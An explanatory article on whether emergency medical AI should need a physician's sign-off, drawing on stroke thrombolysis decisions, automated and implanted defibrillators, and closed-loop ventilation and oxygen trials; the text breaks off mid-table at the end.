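# When medical AI should need a physician's approval in emergencies

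## Emergency decisions, medical AI and what physician sign-off means

Physician sign-off is the approval a physician must give before an AI system's proposed action goes ahead. Hospitals already rely on similar approvals. For example, a nurse who thinks a patient needs a drug usually needs a doctor's order for it. AI raises the question of approval again because software can now read a scan, search a medical record and propose a treatment in seconds, and could also deliver the treatment if connected to the right pump. A proposal can wait for a doctor's review in an outpatient clinic, but in an emergency department the wait can injure the patient. A sign-off rule meant to stop bad proposals can therefore harm patients by delaying treatment that the AI was right to propose.

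In an invented but ordinary case, a 74-year-old woman arrives at hospital an hour after her right arm went limp and her speech stopped making sense. A brain scan shows no bleeding, and all the signs point to a stroke from a blocked artery. A drug could dissolve the clot, but her medication list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. She cannot say whether she took this morning's tablet, and her daughter is not answering the phone. If she took it, the clot-dissolving drug may be more likely to cause bleeding in her brain. If she skipped it, withholding the drug could leave her needlessly disabled. Software with access to her record could estimate both risks before the doctor finishes reading the list. Should it only advise, start treatment once a physician approves, or start treatment without approval?

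Zupan, Šabovič and Frol (2026) note in a letter to the editor that about one in ten people with this kind of stroke is, like her, taking an oral blood thinner on arrival.

### Stroke, thrombolysis and the danger of bleeding

An ischaemic stroke happens when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Some of the tissue beyond the blockage dies quickly, but the tissue around it survives for a while and can recover if blood flow returns. Thrombolysis uses a drug, alteplase or tenecteplase, to dissolve the clot. The standard window for this treatment closes 4.5 hours after symptoms begin.

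Within that window, sooner is better, because each minute of delay destroys brain tissue that treatment could have saved. In *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the American Heart Association's current guideline, Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) advise doctors not to wait for blood-clotting tests unless something suggests an abnormal result, and not to order an MRI first to look for tiny old bleeds. They also consider it justified to treat an otherwise eligible adult with disabling symptoms who cannot consent and has no representative at hand. Stroke medicine has already dropped several checks on the reasoning that patients lose more by waiting than they would gain from the check. The same reasoning applies to a physician's approval of a machine's proposal, which is one more check.

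The main danger of thrombolysis is symptomatic intracranial haemorrhage (sICH), bleeding inside the skull that makes the patient worse. Purrucker and colleagues, in *Intracranial hemorrhage after ischemic stroke in patients on direct oral anticoagulants*, found that the odds of sICH were about 4.4 times higher in patients who received thrombolysis than in those who did not (confidence interval 1.6 to 12). The comparison did not adjust for other differences between the groups.

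Apixaban is a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), and it is unclear how much a recent dose adds to that danger. Guidelines generally discourage thrombolysis within 48 hours of a dose. Zupan, Šabovič and colleagues (2026), in *Intravenous thrombolysis in acute ischemic stroke after recent direct oral anticoagulant intake*, point out that this advice rests mostly on expert consensus, and that registries have found no clear excess of bleeding among patients whom doctors treated anyway. Those doctors presumably chose patients who looked safe to treat, so the registries are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, and no randomised trial has yet settled the question.

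Knowing that the woman in the example had a "recent dose" also doesn't establish how active the drug is in her blood. *Recent intake of direct oral anticoagulants and acute ischemic stroke*, a study from University Hospital Essen in Germany, analysed blood measurements from 469 stroke patients who had reportedly taken a DOAC recently. The drug's activity was at or below 30 nanograms per millilitre in 28% of them and above 100 in 45%.

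### Four forms of control

A system that can propose a treatment can stand in several relations to the treatment itself.

| Form of control | What the system does | Who can stop the treatment, and when | If the physician does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Shows a risk score or a recommendation | Nobody has to: treatment starts only when a clinician orders it | Nothing happens |
| Sign-off before action | Prepares a specific action and holds it | The physician, by refusing or withholding approval | The action stays on hold |
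| Action with a veto window | Announces an action and starts a countdown | The physician, until the countdown ends | The action goes ahead |
| Autonomous action with later review | Acts at once | Nobody beforehand; staff may interrupt a treatment still under way, and reviewers can change the rules for later patients | The action has already happened |

The last column matters most in an emergency, because emergency physicians are often busy with other patients. Suppose the only physician on duty is resuscitating someone else when the proposal for the woman on apixaban appears. Both a sign-off rule and a veto window nominally keep a physician in control, but under a sign-off rule she goes untreated until the physician is free, while under a veto window she gets the drug without any person having looked at her case.

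Sign-off also leaves more room than advice for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A physician asked for sign-off only has to approve a finished decision, while a clinician who receives advice still has to put the decision together.

Whether anyone can still stop treatment after it begins depends on the drug. Alteplase is infused over an hour, with a tenth of the dose given in the first minute, so a physician who arrives ten minutes late and disagrees can stop the infusion with roughly three-quarters of the dose undelivered. Tenecteplase is a single injection lasting five to ten seconds. Prabhakaran and colleagues tell staff to stop the alteplase infusion if a patient starts to bleed, or the tenecteplase "if still being pushed", but the injection is so short that the second instruction will rarely be of use. They also think tenecteplase can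 replace alteplase as the drug of choice, largely because it is easier to give. A hospital that makes this switch loses the chance to stop treatment partway, so any veto has to come before the injection.

Sign-off applies to individual actions, so one system can work under several forms of control at once. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps using other software. They consider the distinction between recommending an action and carrying it out critical. In the applications they describe, agents search records, retrieve guidelines and run calculations, while clinicians keep control of final decisions and interventions. For a stroke patient, an agent might, without asking anyone, page the stroke team and ask the pharmacy to prepare a syringe, then wait for approval before the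 injection. A rule that requires sign-off for only some cases or actions is called conditional oversight, and it is difficult to decide which ones should require it.

### Severity, risk and uncertainty

People who argue for sign-off often say that a decision is "high-stakes". The term can mean that the patient is very ill, that the intervention can do great harm, or that the right choice is unclear. A decision is often high-stakes in one of these senses but not in another.

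Doctors score the severity of a stroke on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which runs from 0 to 42. The treatment decision can be easy even when the score is high. Someone with a severe stroke, a clean scan, a known time of onset and no bleeding risks should get the drug fast. Cardiac arrest is even more extreme, yet a defibrillator may determine by itself whether a shock is appropriate. The decision can also be important when the score is low. Leg weakness that leaves a person unable to walk may score only 2, but Prabhakaran and colleagues count it as disabling.

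A physician may also have to approve a risky treatment when the decision is fairly clear. For example, many stroke patients already take two antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin and clopidogrel. Their risk of sICH from thrombolysis is about 1.2 percentage points higher than that of patients taking no antiplatelet drugs, but the expected benefit of treatment is about 8 percentage points, so the guideline recommends it.

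Treatment decisions can be uncertain even when a stroke is mild. Mild weakness in one hand may or may not be disabling, depending on what the person does with the hand, and Prabhakaran and colleagues say the clinician should work this out with the patient and family. In a trial among people with mild, non-disabling strokes, 78% of those given alteplase had a good outcome after 90 days, compared with 81% of those given aspirin, so giving alteplase to a patient whose stroke is not disabling adds a bleeding risk without any benefit.

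Sometimes the patient makes the final decision. *Intravenous Tenecteplase for Acute Ischemic Stroke During Active Menstruation* (Baisden, Preston and colleagues, 2024) describes a 51-year-old woman whose period was a possible reason for caution about the clot-dissolving drug, because staff cannot easily press on the site of menstrual bleeding. She chose the drug, had no complications and recovered completely. One good result cannot show that the choice was right, but it was hers to make, and rules on physician approval of medical AI should leave room for patients to make such choices.

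The case of the woman on apixaban is difficult because nobody knows what is in her blood or how much it matters, not because she is severely ill or the drug is dangerous. A physician's approval helps only if the physician can supply some of the missing information. He might reach the daughter, get a rapid drug-level test, or notice bruises from a fall that was never recorded. If the information would have to come from a trial that nobody has finished, the physician can only guess as well.

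### What AI does in emergency departments in 2026

Nearly all AI now used in emergency departments gives advice. Its best-studied use is triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Across four studies of adults, AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration with a pooled AUC of 0.874, which means a model ranks a patient who got worse above one who did not about 87% of the time. Under the reviewers' modelled assumptions, AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms. The reviewers do not think these findings establish that AI triage improves patient outcomes or is ready for routine use.

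Hospitals are adopting AI for triage anyway. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts is expanding an AI tool for its triage nurses. The most informative figures come from Taylor and colleagues' study of a triage tool in three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system, published in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, June 2026) describes the tool and follows up the study with an economic analysis.

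The tool uses what staff record on arrival, such as age, vital signs, main complaint and existing illnesses, to predict three outcomes: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. It converts the predictions into a suggested urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and shows this to the nurse within seconds, with reasons in plain language. The nurse can accept the suggestion or choose another level.

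The three departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after at each site, covering about 175,000 visits. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the middle level, where people tend to wait longest, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

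A before-and-after comparison with no control hospitals is a weak design, especially in years when the pandemic kept changing who came to hospital. Levin and another of the researchers stand to earn royalties from the technology and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, whose group sells it. Shorter stays also don't show whether the patients who were moved to less urgent levels belonged there. Still, if the old rate had held, about 10,000 fewer visits would have been assigned to the least urgent levels. Even if the tool caused only part of that difference, it changed the care of thousands of people, although it only gave advice, nurses could overrule it each time, and no physician signed off. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* (2025), Amiot and Potier, two emergency physicians in France, worry about this kind of influence because an unexplained "low priority" label can leave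 a sick patient waiting. They want hospitals to set up quick ways to override it.

Imaging software looks for bleeding, blocked arteries and other urgent findings on scans, and can move a worrying scan up the radiologist's list. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes a Toronto tool that goes further by helping emergency physicians decide which patients with head injuries need a neurosurgeon urgently. In an earlier study it predicted the need for surgery as accurately as neurosurgeons did, and its makers were preparing to validate it in 12 Ontario hospitals.

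Warnings of sepsis or sudden deterioration have a more mixed record. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) contrasts a widely known sepsis model that did much worse than expected when outsiders tested it with another warning system whose introduction at several hospitals was associated with better outcomes. Glauser reports that one sepsis algorithm had learned to treat antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes raised the alarm only after a doctor had acted. A Boston emergency physician told her it was "like a sword fight" to close the pop-ups from existing algorithms.

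Physicians also consult language models on their own initiative. A Vancouver emergency physician told Glauser that he uses OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published research, and checks the sources it links to. He had used it, for example, to find alternatives to a medication that had caused a patient's swelling. Each doctor largely decides how far to trust such tools. Ashiq and colleagues accept that language models now handle complex clinical reasoning in experiments, but argue that the models should not make emergency decisions autonomously, because they can generate false information or omit important facts, and emergency doctors have little time to catch these errors.

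No known AI system gives thrombolysis on its own. Software may flag the blocked artery and alert the stroke team, but a clinician decides whether to give the drug and a person injects it. For patients who recently took a DOAC, Zupan and colleagues describe even AI-assisted advice as investigational, and they would prefer to see prospective evidence before prediction tools replace the existing eligibility criteria.

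## Life-support machines that already act without approval

For decades, machines have started some emergency treatments without a doctor's approval. Defibrillators in airports and implanted in patients' chests do this, and some ventilators and oxygen devices adjust treatment from moment to moment. Most of these machines follow fairly simple rules that engineers wrote in advance. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from autonomous AI, which applies complex models learned from data. Researchers have still learned a good deal from large trials of the older machines about what happens when nobody approves each treatment.

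### Automated external defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of contracting, and blood stops flowing. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm if it comes soon enough. *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that survival falls by 10 to 12% for each minute without a shock, or by 3 to 4% if someone is giving chest compressions. A bystander who spent three minutes getting a physician on the phone before giving a shock would considerably reduce the patient's chance of survival.

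An automated external defibrillator (AED) picks up the heart's electrical signal through two sticky pads on the chest, which also deliver the shock. A normal heartbeat produces a sharp spike followed by a nearly flat stretch, while ventricular fibrillation produces an irregular wavy line. The software measures features such as the speed, height and regularity of the waves, and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation and very fast ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart's lower chambers beat too quickly to pump properly. A flat line is not shockable, because a shock does not help a heart with no electrical activity. The software also has to recognise a fast but normal rhythm. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* points out that an AED should not shock someone who has collapsed without a cardiac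 arrest, or shock a patient again after the first shock has worked.

*Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* lists the American Heart Association's accuracy goals for this classification. Sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms that the device identifies, should exceed 90% for fibrillation with large waves and 75% for rapid ventricular tachycardia. Specificity, the share of non-shockable rhythms that it correctly leaves alone, should exceed 99% for a normal rhythm and 95% for other non-shockable rhythms. It makes sense to be stricter about wrong shocks, because an AED that misses fibrillation can still detect it at the next analysis, about two minutes later, but a shock to a working heart can stop it.

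*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* measured a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real cardiac arrests outside hospital. Rescuers normally have to pause chest compressions for the analysis because compressions distort the signal, but the AEDs in this study began analysing during compressions and then needed a pause of only five seconds. During compressions, the software correctly classified only 86.5% of flat lines, which is below the goal. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, had to use the adult accuracy goals because no paediatric ones exist.

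Neither semi-automatic nor fully automatic AEDs wait for a physician before delivering a shock. A semi-automatic model charges, plays an instruction to stand clear, and delivers the shock when the bystander presses a button. Most bystanders can't read a heart rhythm and have no basis for refusing the shock, so pressing the button mainly confirms that nobody is touching the patient. A fully automatic model plays a warning and then delivers the shock by itself.

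The bystander does something more useful by attaching the pads only to a person who has collapsed and is not breathing normally. If a quarter of such people have a shockable rhythm, an AED with the accuracy measured above would advise about 237 correct shocks and 5 wrong ones per 1,000 people. If the same software checked a healthy person every ten seconds, an error rate of 0.7% would mean about 60 wrong shocks a day. An implanted defibrillator works under these much harder conditions, because it monitors the heart for years and nothing is wrong for nearly all of that time.

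### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) usually senses the heart's electrical signal through a wire inside the heart, though some models use one under the skin. The device tracks the heart rate, and a clinician programs how fast the rhythm must be, and for how long, before treatment may begin. Many ICDs then run further checks to distinguish dangerous ventricular rhythms from fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers, the atria, and are rarely an emergency. They may compare the timing of the upper and lower chambers, or compare the shape of each beat with a stored normal one. If the rhythm still appears dangerous, the device may first try a burst of small, rapid impulses, called antitachycardia pacing, and then a shock.

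All of these checks can fail together. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* shows a recording from a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. The treatment zone began at about 162 beats per minute because the patient had previously had ventricular tachycardia at that rate. The timing between the chambers kept changing, so the software classified them as beating independently, which is a sign of ventricular tachycardia. The beats also matched the stored shape by less than 70% on average, and the device shocked the patient for the wrong rhythm.

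How often implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) give inappropriate shocks depends on the device, the settings and the decade. Older studies found them in 8 to 40% of patients. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports a rate of 7% over four years with modern programming. *Inappropriate therapy and shock rates* covers a trial of 849 patients that compared ICDs placed under the skin with those wired into the heart. In each group, 42 patients, or about one in ten, had some inappropriate treatment. The French study *Long-term outcomes of subcutaneous implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (2025) found inappropriate shocks within five years in 13.8% of 4,924 people with the under-the-skin type.

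The shocks are painful and often traumatic, but it is less clear that they kill. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a trial in which patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die, but people with sicker hearts also have more of the rhythms that trigger these shocks by mistake. The same review reports that patients who got shocks because of a broken wire did not have a worse outlook, while those who got several shocks because of atrial fibrillation did. A broken wire causes shocks without the extra illness, so the illness probably explains at least part of the link between shocks and death.

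Better evidence comes from trials that changed defibrillator settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the best known, MADIT-RIT, which randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three programs.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
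| At 170–199 beats per minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds (2.5 seconds from 250) |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Any appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

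Nearly all of the reduction was in pacing, and the small differences in inappropriate shocks could be due to chance. Appropriate treatment also fell steeply, but patients fainted no more often, which suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms would have stopped by themselves. Deaths fell by about half with the high-rate program. The fall with the delayed program was smaller and could be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.56, confidence interval 0.30 to 1.02). The American College of Cardiology treated the result as a hypothesis needing more study and raised the possibility that the pacing itself does harm.

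Later evidence supports this. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) pooled six studies with 7,687 patients and found 30% lower mortality with restrictive settings. In the four randomised trials, the reduction was 26% (confidence interval 11 to 40%). So even with a machine built for emergencies, waiting a few seconds can help patients if many of the episodes would pass anyway.

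The wait can also be fatal. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* describes ten outpatients whose ICDs were working normally but did not treat fibrillation in time. Five of them died. In *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, Christopher Monkhouse and colleagues explain how hard such cases are to find. In 2020 their clinic at Barts Heart Centre in London reviewed 849 patients with restrictive settings and found no missed ventricular arrhythmia over an average of 20 months. The clinic has since identified six patients, out of more than 4,000, who died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed. Hospitals rarely read an ICD after its owner dies, and most tests of the detection software use episodes from survivors, so the published accuracy figures leave out many of the worst errors. In one trial, researchers read the devices of 24 people who had died suddenly and found that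 six of the devices had responded unsatisfactorily.

These groups are small and selected, and they don't overturn the case for restrictive settings. The randomised trials counted deaths from any cause, including those from missed rhythms, and total deaths still fell. But these groups do show the risk of judging an autonomous machine only by the errors that people notice.

Clinicians often don't use the evidence-based settings. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues checked 1,815 European ICDs implanted between 2018 and 2022 for *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, and found that 68.7% were not programmed with them. More than a third allowed treatment at 180 beats per minute or below. Some patients may have had a good reason for an exception, but surely not two-thirds of them. A physician controls an ICD through its settings, so a poor choice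 affects every later episode without anyone approving it again.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests asking the patient to confirm treatment through a phone app, which would give the patient something like a veto window. This is only a concept, but it has some logic. Fibrillation causes unconsciousness within seconds, so a person who can answer the phone probably does not need a shock at that instant.

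### Ventilators that adjust themselves

A ventilator pushes air, usually through a tube in the windpipe, into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff usually choose the settings and revise them as the patient's condition changes. A closed-loop ventilator measures how its settings affect the patient and keeps correcting them itself.

The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the largest recent trial, describes how one such system, INTELLiVENT-ASV, works. The system measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath and the oxygen saturation of the blood, which a pulse oximeter on the finger estimates using light. It uses the carbon dioxide and the patient's predicted body weight to calculate how much air to move each minute, then finds the combination of breath size and breathing rate that does this with the least work. It uses the oxygen saturation to adjust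 the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.

Clinicians choose the limits by condition and can override them at any time. For normal lungs, the targets are exhaled carbon dioxide of 35 to 45 mmHg and oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. For people whose chronic lung disease leaves them with high carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide range is 45 to 55 mmHg. After a brain injury, the carbon dioxide target is stricter, at about 35 mmHg, and the saturation target rises to 95 to 99%. Clinicians set the pressure between breaths by hand for both of these groups, so the machine controls fewer settings for them than for patients with normal lungs.

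The system can also reduce its support as the patient recovers. It restores the previous level if breathing becomes too weak or stops, oxygen falls, or the circulation becomes unstable. It can run a half-hour test of breathing with minimal help, and ends the test automatically if the patient struggles. Ventilators sound alarms for problems the controller cannot fix, such as a disconnected tube.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of the start of ventilation. The researchers randomised 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201, excluding the rest because they could not get written consent afterwards. Patients on the closed-loop system had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first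 28, against 16.3 with conventional ventilation, but the difference was not significant. Severe shortage of oxygen was less common with the closed-loop system (16.0% against 21.1%), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The comparison group had unusually good care. Staff followed a strict protocol and assessed patients at least three times a day for readiness to breathe with less help, so a hospital with fewer staff might gain more from automation. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes safety is a little too strong. Although about 37% of patients in each group died within 28 days, the confidence interval runs from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk of death on the closed-loop system.

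### Automatic oxygen control

Many more patients need only extra oxygen through a nasal tube or mask. Too little oxygen damages organs, and too much may also do harm. On general wards, nurses may check the flow only every four to eight hours. The Danish company O2matic makes a device that adjusts the flow continuously. *Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices* describes an earlier trial in which one O2matic device changed the flow every second, based on the patient's average blood oxygen saturation over the previous 15 seconds.

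Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) appraises SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of the PRO100 device published in August 2026. Four American hospitals randomised adults who had come in through the emergency department with lung illness, injuries, burns or surgical conditions, and the researchers analysed 300 of them. The device adjusted oxygen flow, up to 15 litres a minute, to a target saturation of 92 to 94%. Clinicians took over if a patient needed more oxygen than that or a ventilator. The PRO100 sounded its alarms only in the patient's room, so each patient also wore an ordinary hospital oximeter connected to central monitoring.

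Patients on the device spent 85% of the time in the acceptable saturation range of 90 to 96%, against 63% for patients whose oxygen was adjusted by staff. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Patients on the device also spent less time with a saturation below 88% (2.0% against 3.6%). Fourteen patients on the device and eleven in the other group developed respiratory failure, and four patients on the device and five in the other group died. These numbers are too small to show whether the device affects either outcome. Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, reports that staff made fewer manual adjustments and that US regulators had not cleared the device for commercial use.

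The trial also exposed a weakness that the device shares with any feedback system. It keeps its own sensor's reading in range, even if that reading is wrong. The improvement was 28 percentage points by the device's sensor but only 14 by the separate hospital sensor. In one sleeping patient, a poor signal led the device to raise the flow to 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The researchers afterwards required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute.

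The largest test of clinical outcomes was in extremely premature babies, whose oxygen levels drop often. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, randomised 1,082 of them in 32 intensive care units in Europe and China. Of the babies with automatic control, 39% died or had a major complication of the lungs, bowel or eyes, compared with 41% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial stopped early because recruitment was slow. Staff reported four serious software incidents, none of which caused apparent harm. The researchers want hospitals to test these algorithms before using them routinely.

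Automatic control can also hide a deterioration, as *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns. If a patient's lungs are failing while the device turns the oxygen up, the saturation on the monitor may look steady. Staff then need an alarm on how much oxygen the device is giving, as well as one on the saturation.

### Why these machines can act alone

Each of these devices responds to a signal it measures directly, and can do only a few things in response. For example, an AED can shock or not shock, and an oxygen controller can turn the flow up or down. Researchers can therefore compare the machine's output with a correct answer, or at least a target, over thousands of episodes. A person also sets each device's limits beforehand, although the record of ICD programming suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds.

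Devices act without a physician's approval for different reasons. A defibrillator does so because a patient in fibrillation may die before the physician answers. Oxygen control is seldom so urgent, but a device that can adjust the flow every second would need tens of thousands of approvals a day. It can do without them partly because a bad adjustment is usually small and the device can correct it after the next measurement. If the measurement itself is wrong, as with the sleeping patient, the device doesn't correct the error.

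The decision about the woman on apixaban is also urgent, and an injection is a narrow enough action. But no bedside sensor continuously measures the apixaban in her blood, and a machine could not reduce the dose of tenecteplase a few seconds after injecting it. The good record of defibrillators is therefore weak evidence that software should decide alone how to treat her.

### Adjusting, starting and withdrawing life support

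These trials tested only part of life support, so they don't show that all of it is safe to automate. In ACTiVE, physicians had already decided to put each patient on a ventilator, and clinicians still decided when to take the breathing tube out. The trial also excluded people with severe obesity, certain lung and nerve diseases, or unreliable oximeter readings. SAVE-O2 AI's results apply to fairly stable patients. It left out 252 patients because clinicians expected them to need stronger breathing support soon, and another 65 because their clinical teams could not accept one of the two methods of adjusting oxygen.

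Deciding whether to intubate, which means putting in the breathing tube, takes more than an oximeter reading. Imagine two patients who both have a saturation of 86% on a high flow of oxygen. One is a young man with pneumonia who is visibly tiring. The other is a woman who has had severe lung disease for years, whose saturation is usually about 88%, and who has told her family that she never wants to be on a ventilator again. Intubation also usually requires drugs that sedate and paralyse the patient, and if the tube then won't go in, the patient may be worse off than before.

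People who work in intensive care seem to draw a similar line. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) builds on an earlier study of 19 data scientists and 61 nurses and physicians, who favoured a high level of automation for monitoring patients but only partial automation for diagnosing them and prescribing treatment. Their preferences are evidence of what professionals find acceptable, not of what is safest.

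Starting life support does not always require a physician. An AED can do it even when nobody at the scene knows the patient's wishes. This is defensible because someone in fibrillation will die without a shock, and most people would want one. People are more likely to disagree about intubation, and there are often a few minutes to ask.

Withdrawing life support is a different kind of decision from reducing it. A closed-loop ventilator reduces its help when the patient can manage with less, and it can restore that help if the patient falters. When doctors withdraw a ventilator from a dying person, they expect the person to die. Their reasons include the patient's wishes, the chance of a recovery the patient would value, and what the family knows of both, and better control of carbon dioxide does not help them decide whether to stop.

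A machine that acts alone can also keep acting for too long if nobody decides to stop it. An ICD will keep shocking a dying patient unless someone switches off its shock function. *Half of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients remain at risk of painful shocks* found that clinicians had switched this function off before death in only 43% of the devices examined, although the share has risen above half in the past decade.

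## What makes a decision to give clot-dissolving drugs borderline

Many decisions about thrombolysis are easy because the guideline gives a clear answer and nearly every stroke team would follow it. A case is borderline when the guideline leaves the choice to judgement or when competent teams disagree. These two criteria overlap less than one might expect. For example, some patients with no listed reason for caution would get the drug at one hospital but not at another.

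### The decision step by step

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives with a weak left arm and leg. Under the 2026 guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues, staff have to settle seven things before giving him a clot-dissolving drug: his blood glucose, whether his symptoms are disabling, when they began, what the brain scan shows, how likely he is to bleed, whether he consents, and the dose.

Staff can measure blood glucose with a finger prick. A level below 50 or above 400 milligrams per decilitre can produce symptoms that look like a stroke, so staff correct it and examine the patient again. If disabling symptoms remain, they can still give the drug.

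Doctors count the time from when the symptoms began or, if nobody saw that, from when the patient was last known to be well. If his wife said goodnight to him at 11 p.m. and found him with stroke symptoms at 7 a.m., eight hours have passed under the standard rule, even if the stroke happened at 6:30 a.m.

A plain CT scan is enough for most patients. Staff use it mainly to rule out bleeding, which can cause the same symptoms and would get worse with the drug. Mild or moderate early signs of damage are not a reason to withhold the drug, but a clearly dark area is, because it suggests that the stroke began earlier than the family thinks.

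Staff also look for anything that makes bleeding more likely, such as a recent operation or a blood thinner. They discuss the risks and benefits with the man or his family if they can.

Staff choose the dose of tenecteplase from a chart with five steps, from 15 mg for people under 60 kg to 25 mg for people of 90 kg or more. A man of about 82 kg gets 22.5 mg, and Prabhakaran and colleagues tell staff not to delay treatment to find out his exact weight. But a Norwegian trial of a much higher dose, 0.4 mg per kilogram instead of the usual 0.25, was stopped early because patients on tenecteplase did worse than those on the standard dose of alteplase.

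Software could probably check the patient's glucose and calculate the dose about as well as a person. Most of the judgement goes into deciding whether the symptoms are disabling, when they started and how likely the patient is to bleed.

Doubt about the diagnosis rarely makes the decision hard. A migraine or a seizure can mimic a stroke, but clot-dissolving drugs cause bleeding in the brain in only about 0.5% of people who have such a mimic instead of a stroke. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore advise against delaying treatment for more tests unless the suspected mimic would raise the risk of bleeding. Staff can be unsure of an important fact and still know what to do, as long as a wrong guess does little harm.

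### Why "disabling" depends on the patient

The NIHSS adds up points for separate signs, such as weakness in each limb or trouble with speech. A person whose only sign is one leg too weak to stay raised against gravity therefore scores only 2, even if they cannot walk.

For patients who score 5 or less, Prabhakaran and colleagues want clinicians to consider whether, if the symptoms never improved, the patient could still wash and dress, walk, use the toilet, keep clean, eat and return to any job she has. Losing half the field of vision or having severe difficulty with language would typically count as clearly disabling, but a drooping face, numbness on one side or mild clumsiness in someone who can still walk may not.

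Mild difficulty with language is on the second list, provided the person can still communicate meaningfully. A retired man who lives with his wife might manage despite losing a few words, but the same loss could end a court interpreter's career. Software can add up both patients' NIHSS scores, but it can't distinguish their cases without knowing how they live.

This definition comes from PRISMS, which used it to decide whom to enrol. The trial found that people with mild, non-disabling strokes did no better on alteplase than on aspirin, but that result applies only to patients whom a doctor had already judged not to be disabled. A doctor who calls fewer strokes disabling than PRISMS did will withhold the drug from people the trial never studied.

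A 2023 trial in minor, non-disabling stroke found that two antiplatelet drugs worked no worse than alteplase, and that more patients on alteplase bled or got worse early on. Zachrison, Adeoye and Scott's guideline summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, therefore recommends the two antiplatelet drugs over alteplase for these patients. This firm advice applies only once somebody has decided that the stroke is not disabling. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that the field has no standard definition of a non-disabling stroke, and they list the subjectivity of this judgement among the problems research still has to solve.

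### Three bands of bleeding risk

For patients with another illness or a recent event, the guideline has a colour-coded table with three bands. Guideline Central's pocket edition, *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), reproduces the table in full sentences.

| Band | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit generally greater than the risk of bleeding | Unruptured aneurysm in the brain; torn artery in the neck; heart attack long ago; recreational drug use; doubt about whether this is a stroke | Treatment is usually worth considering or giving |
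| Relative contraindication | DOAC within 48 hours; another ischaemic stroke within three months; an earlier brain bleed; major injury between 14 days and three months ago; pregnancy; existing disability | Decide for the individual, often with a specialist |
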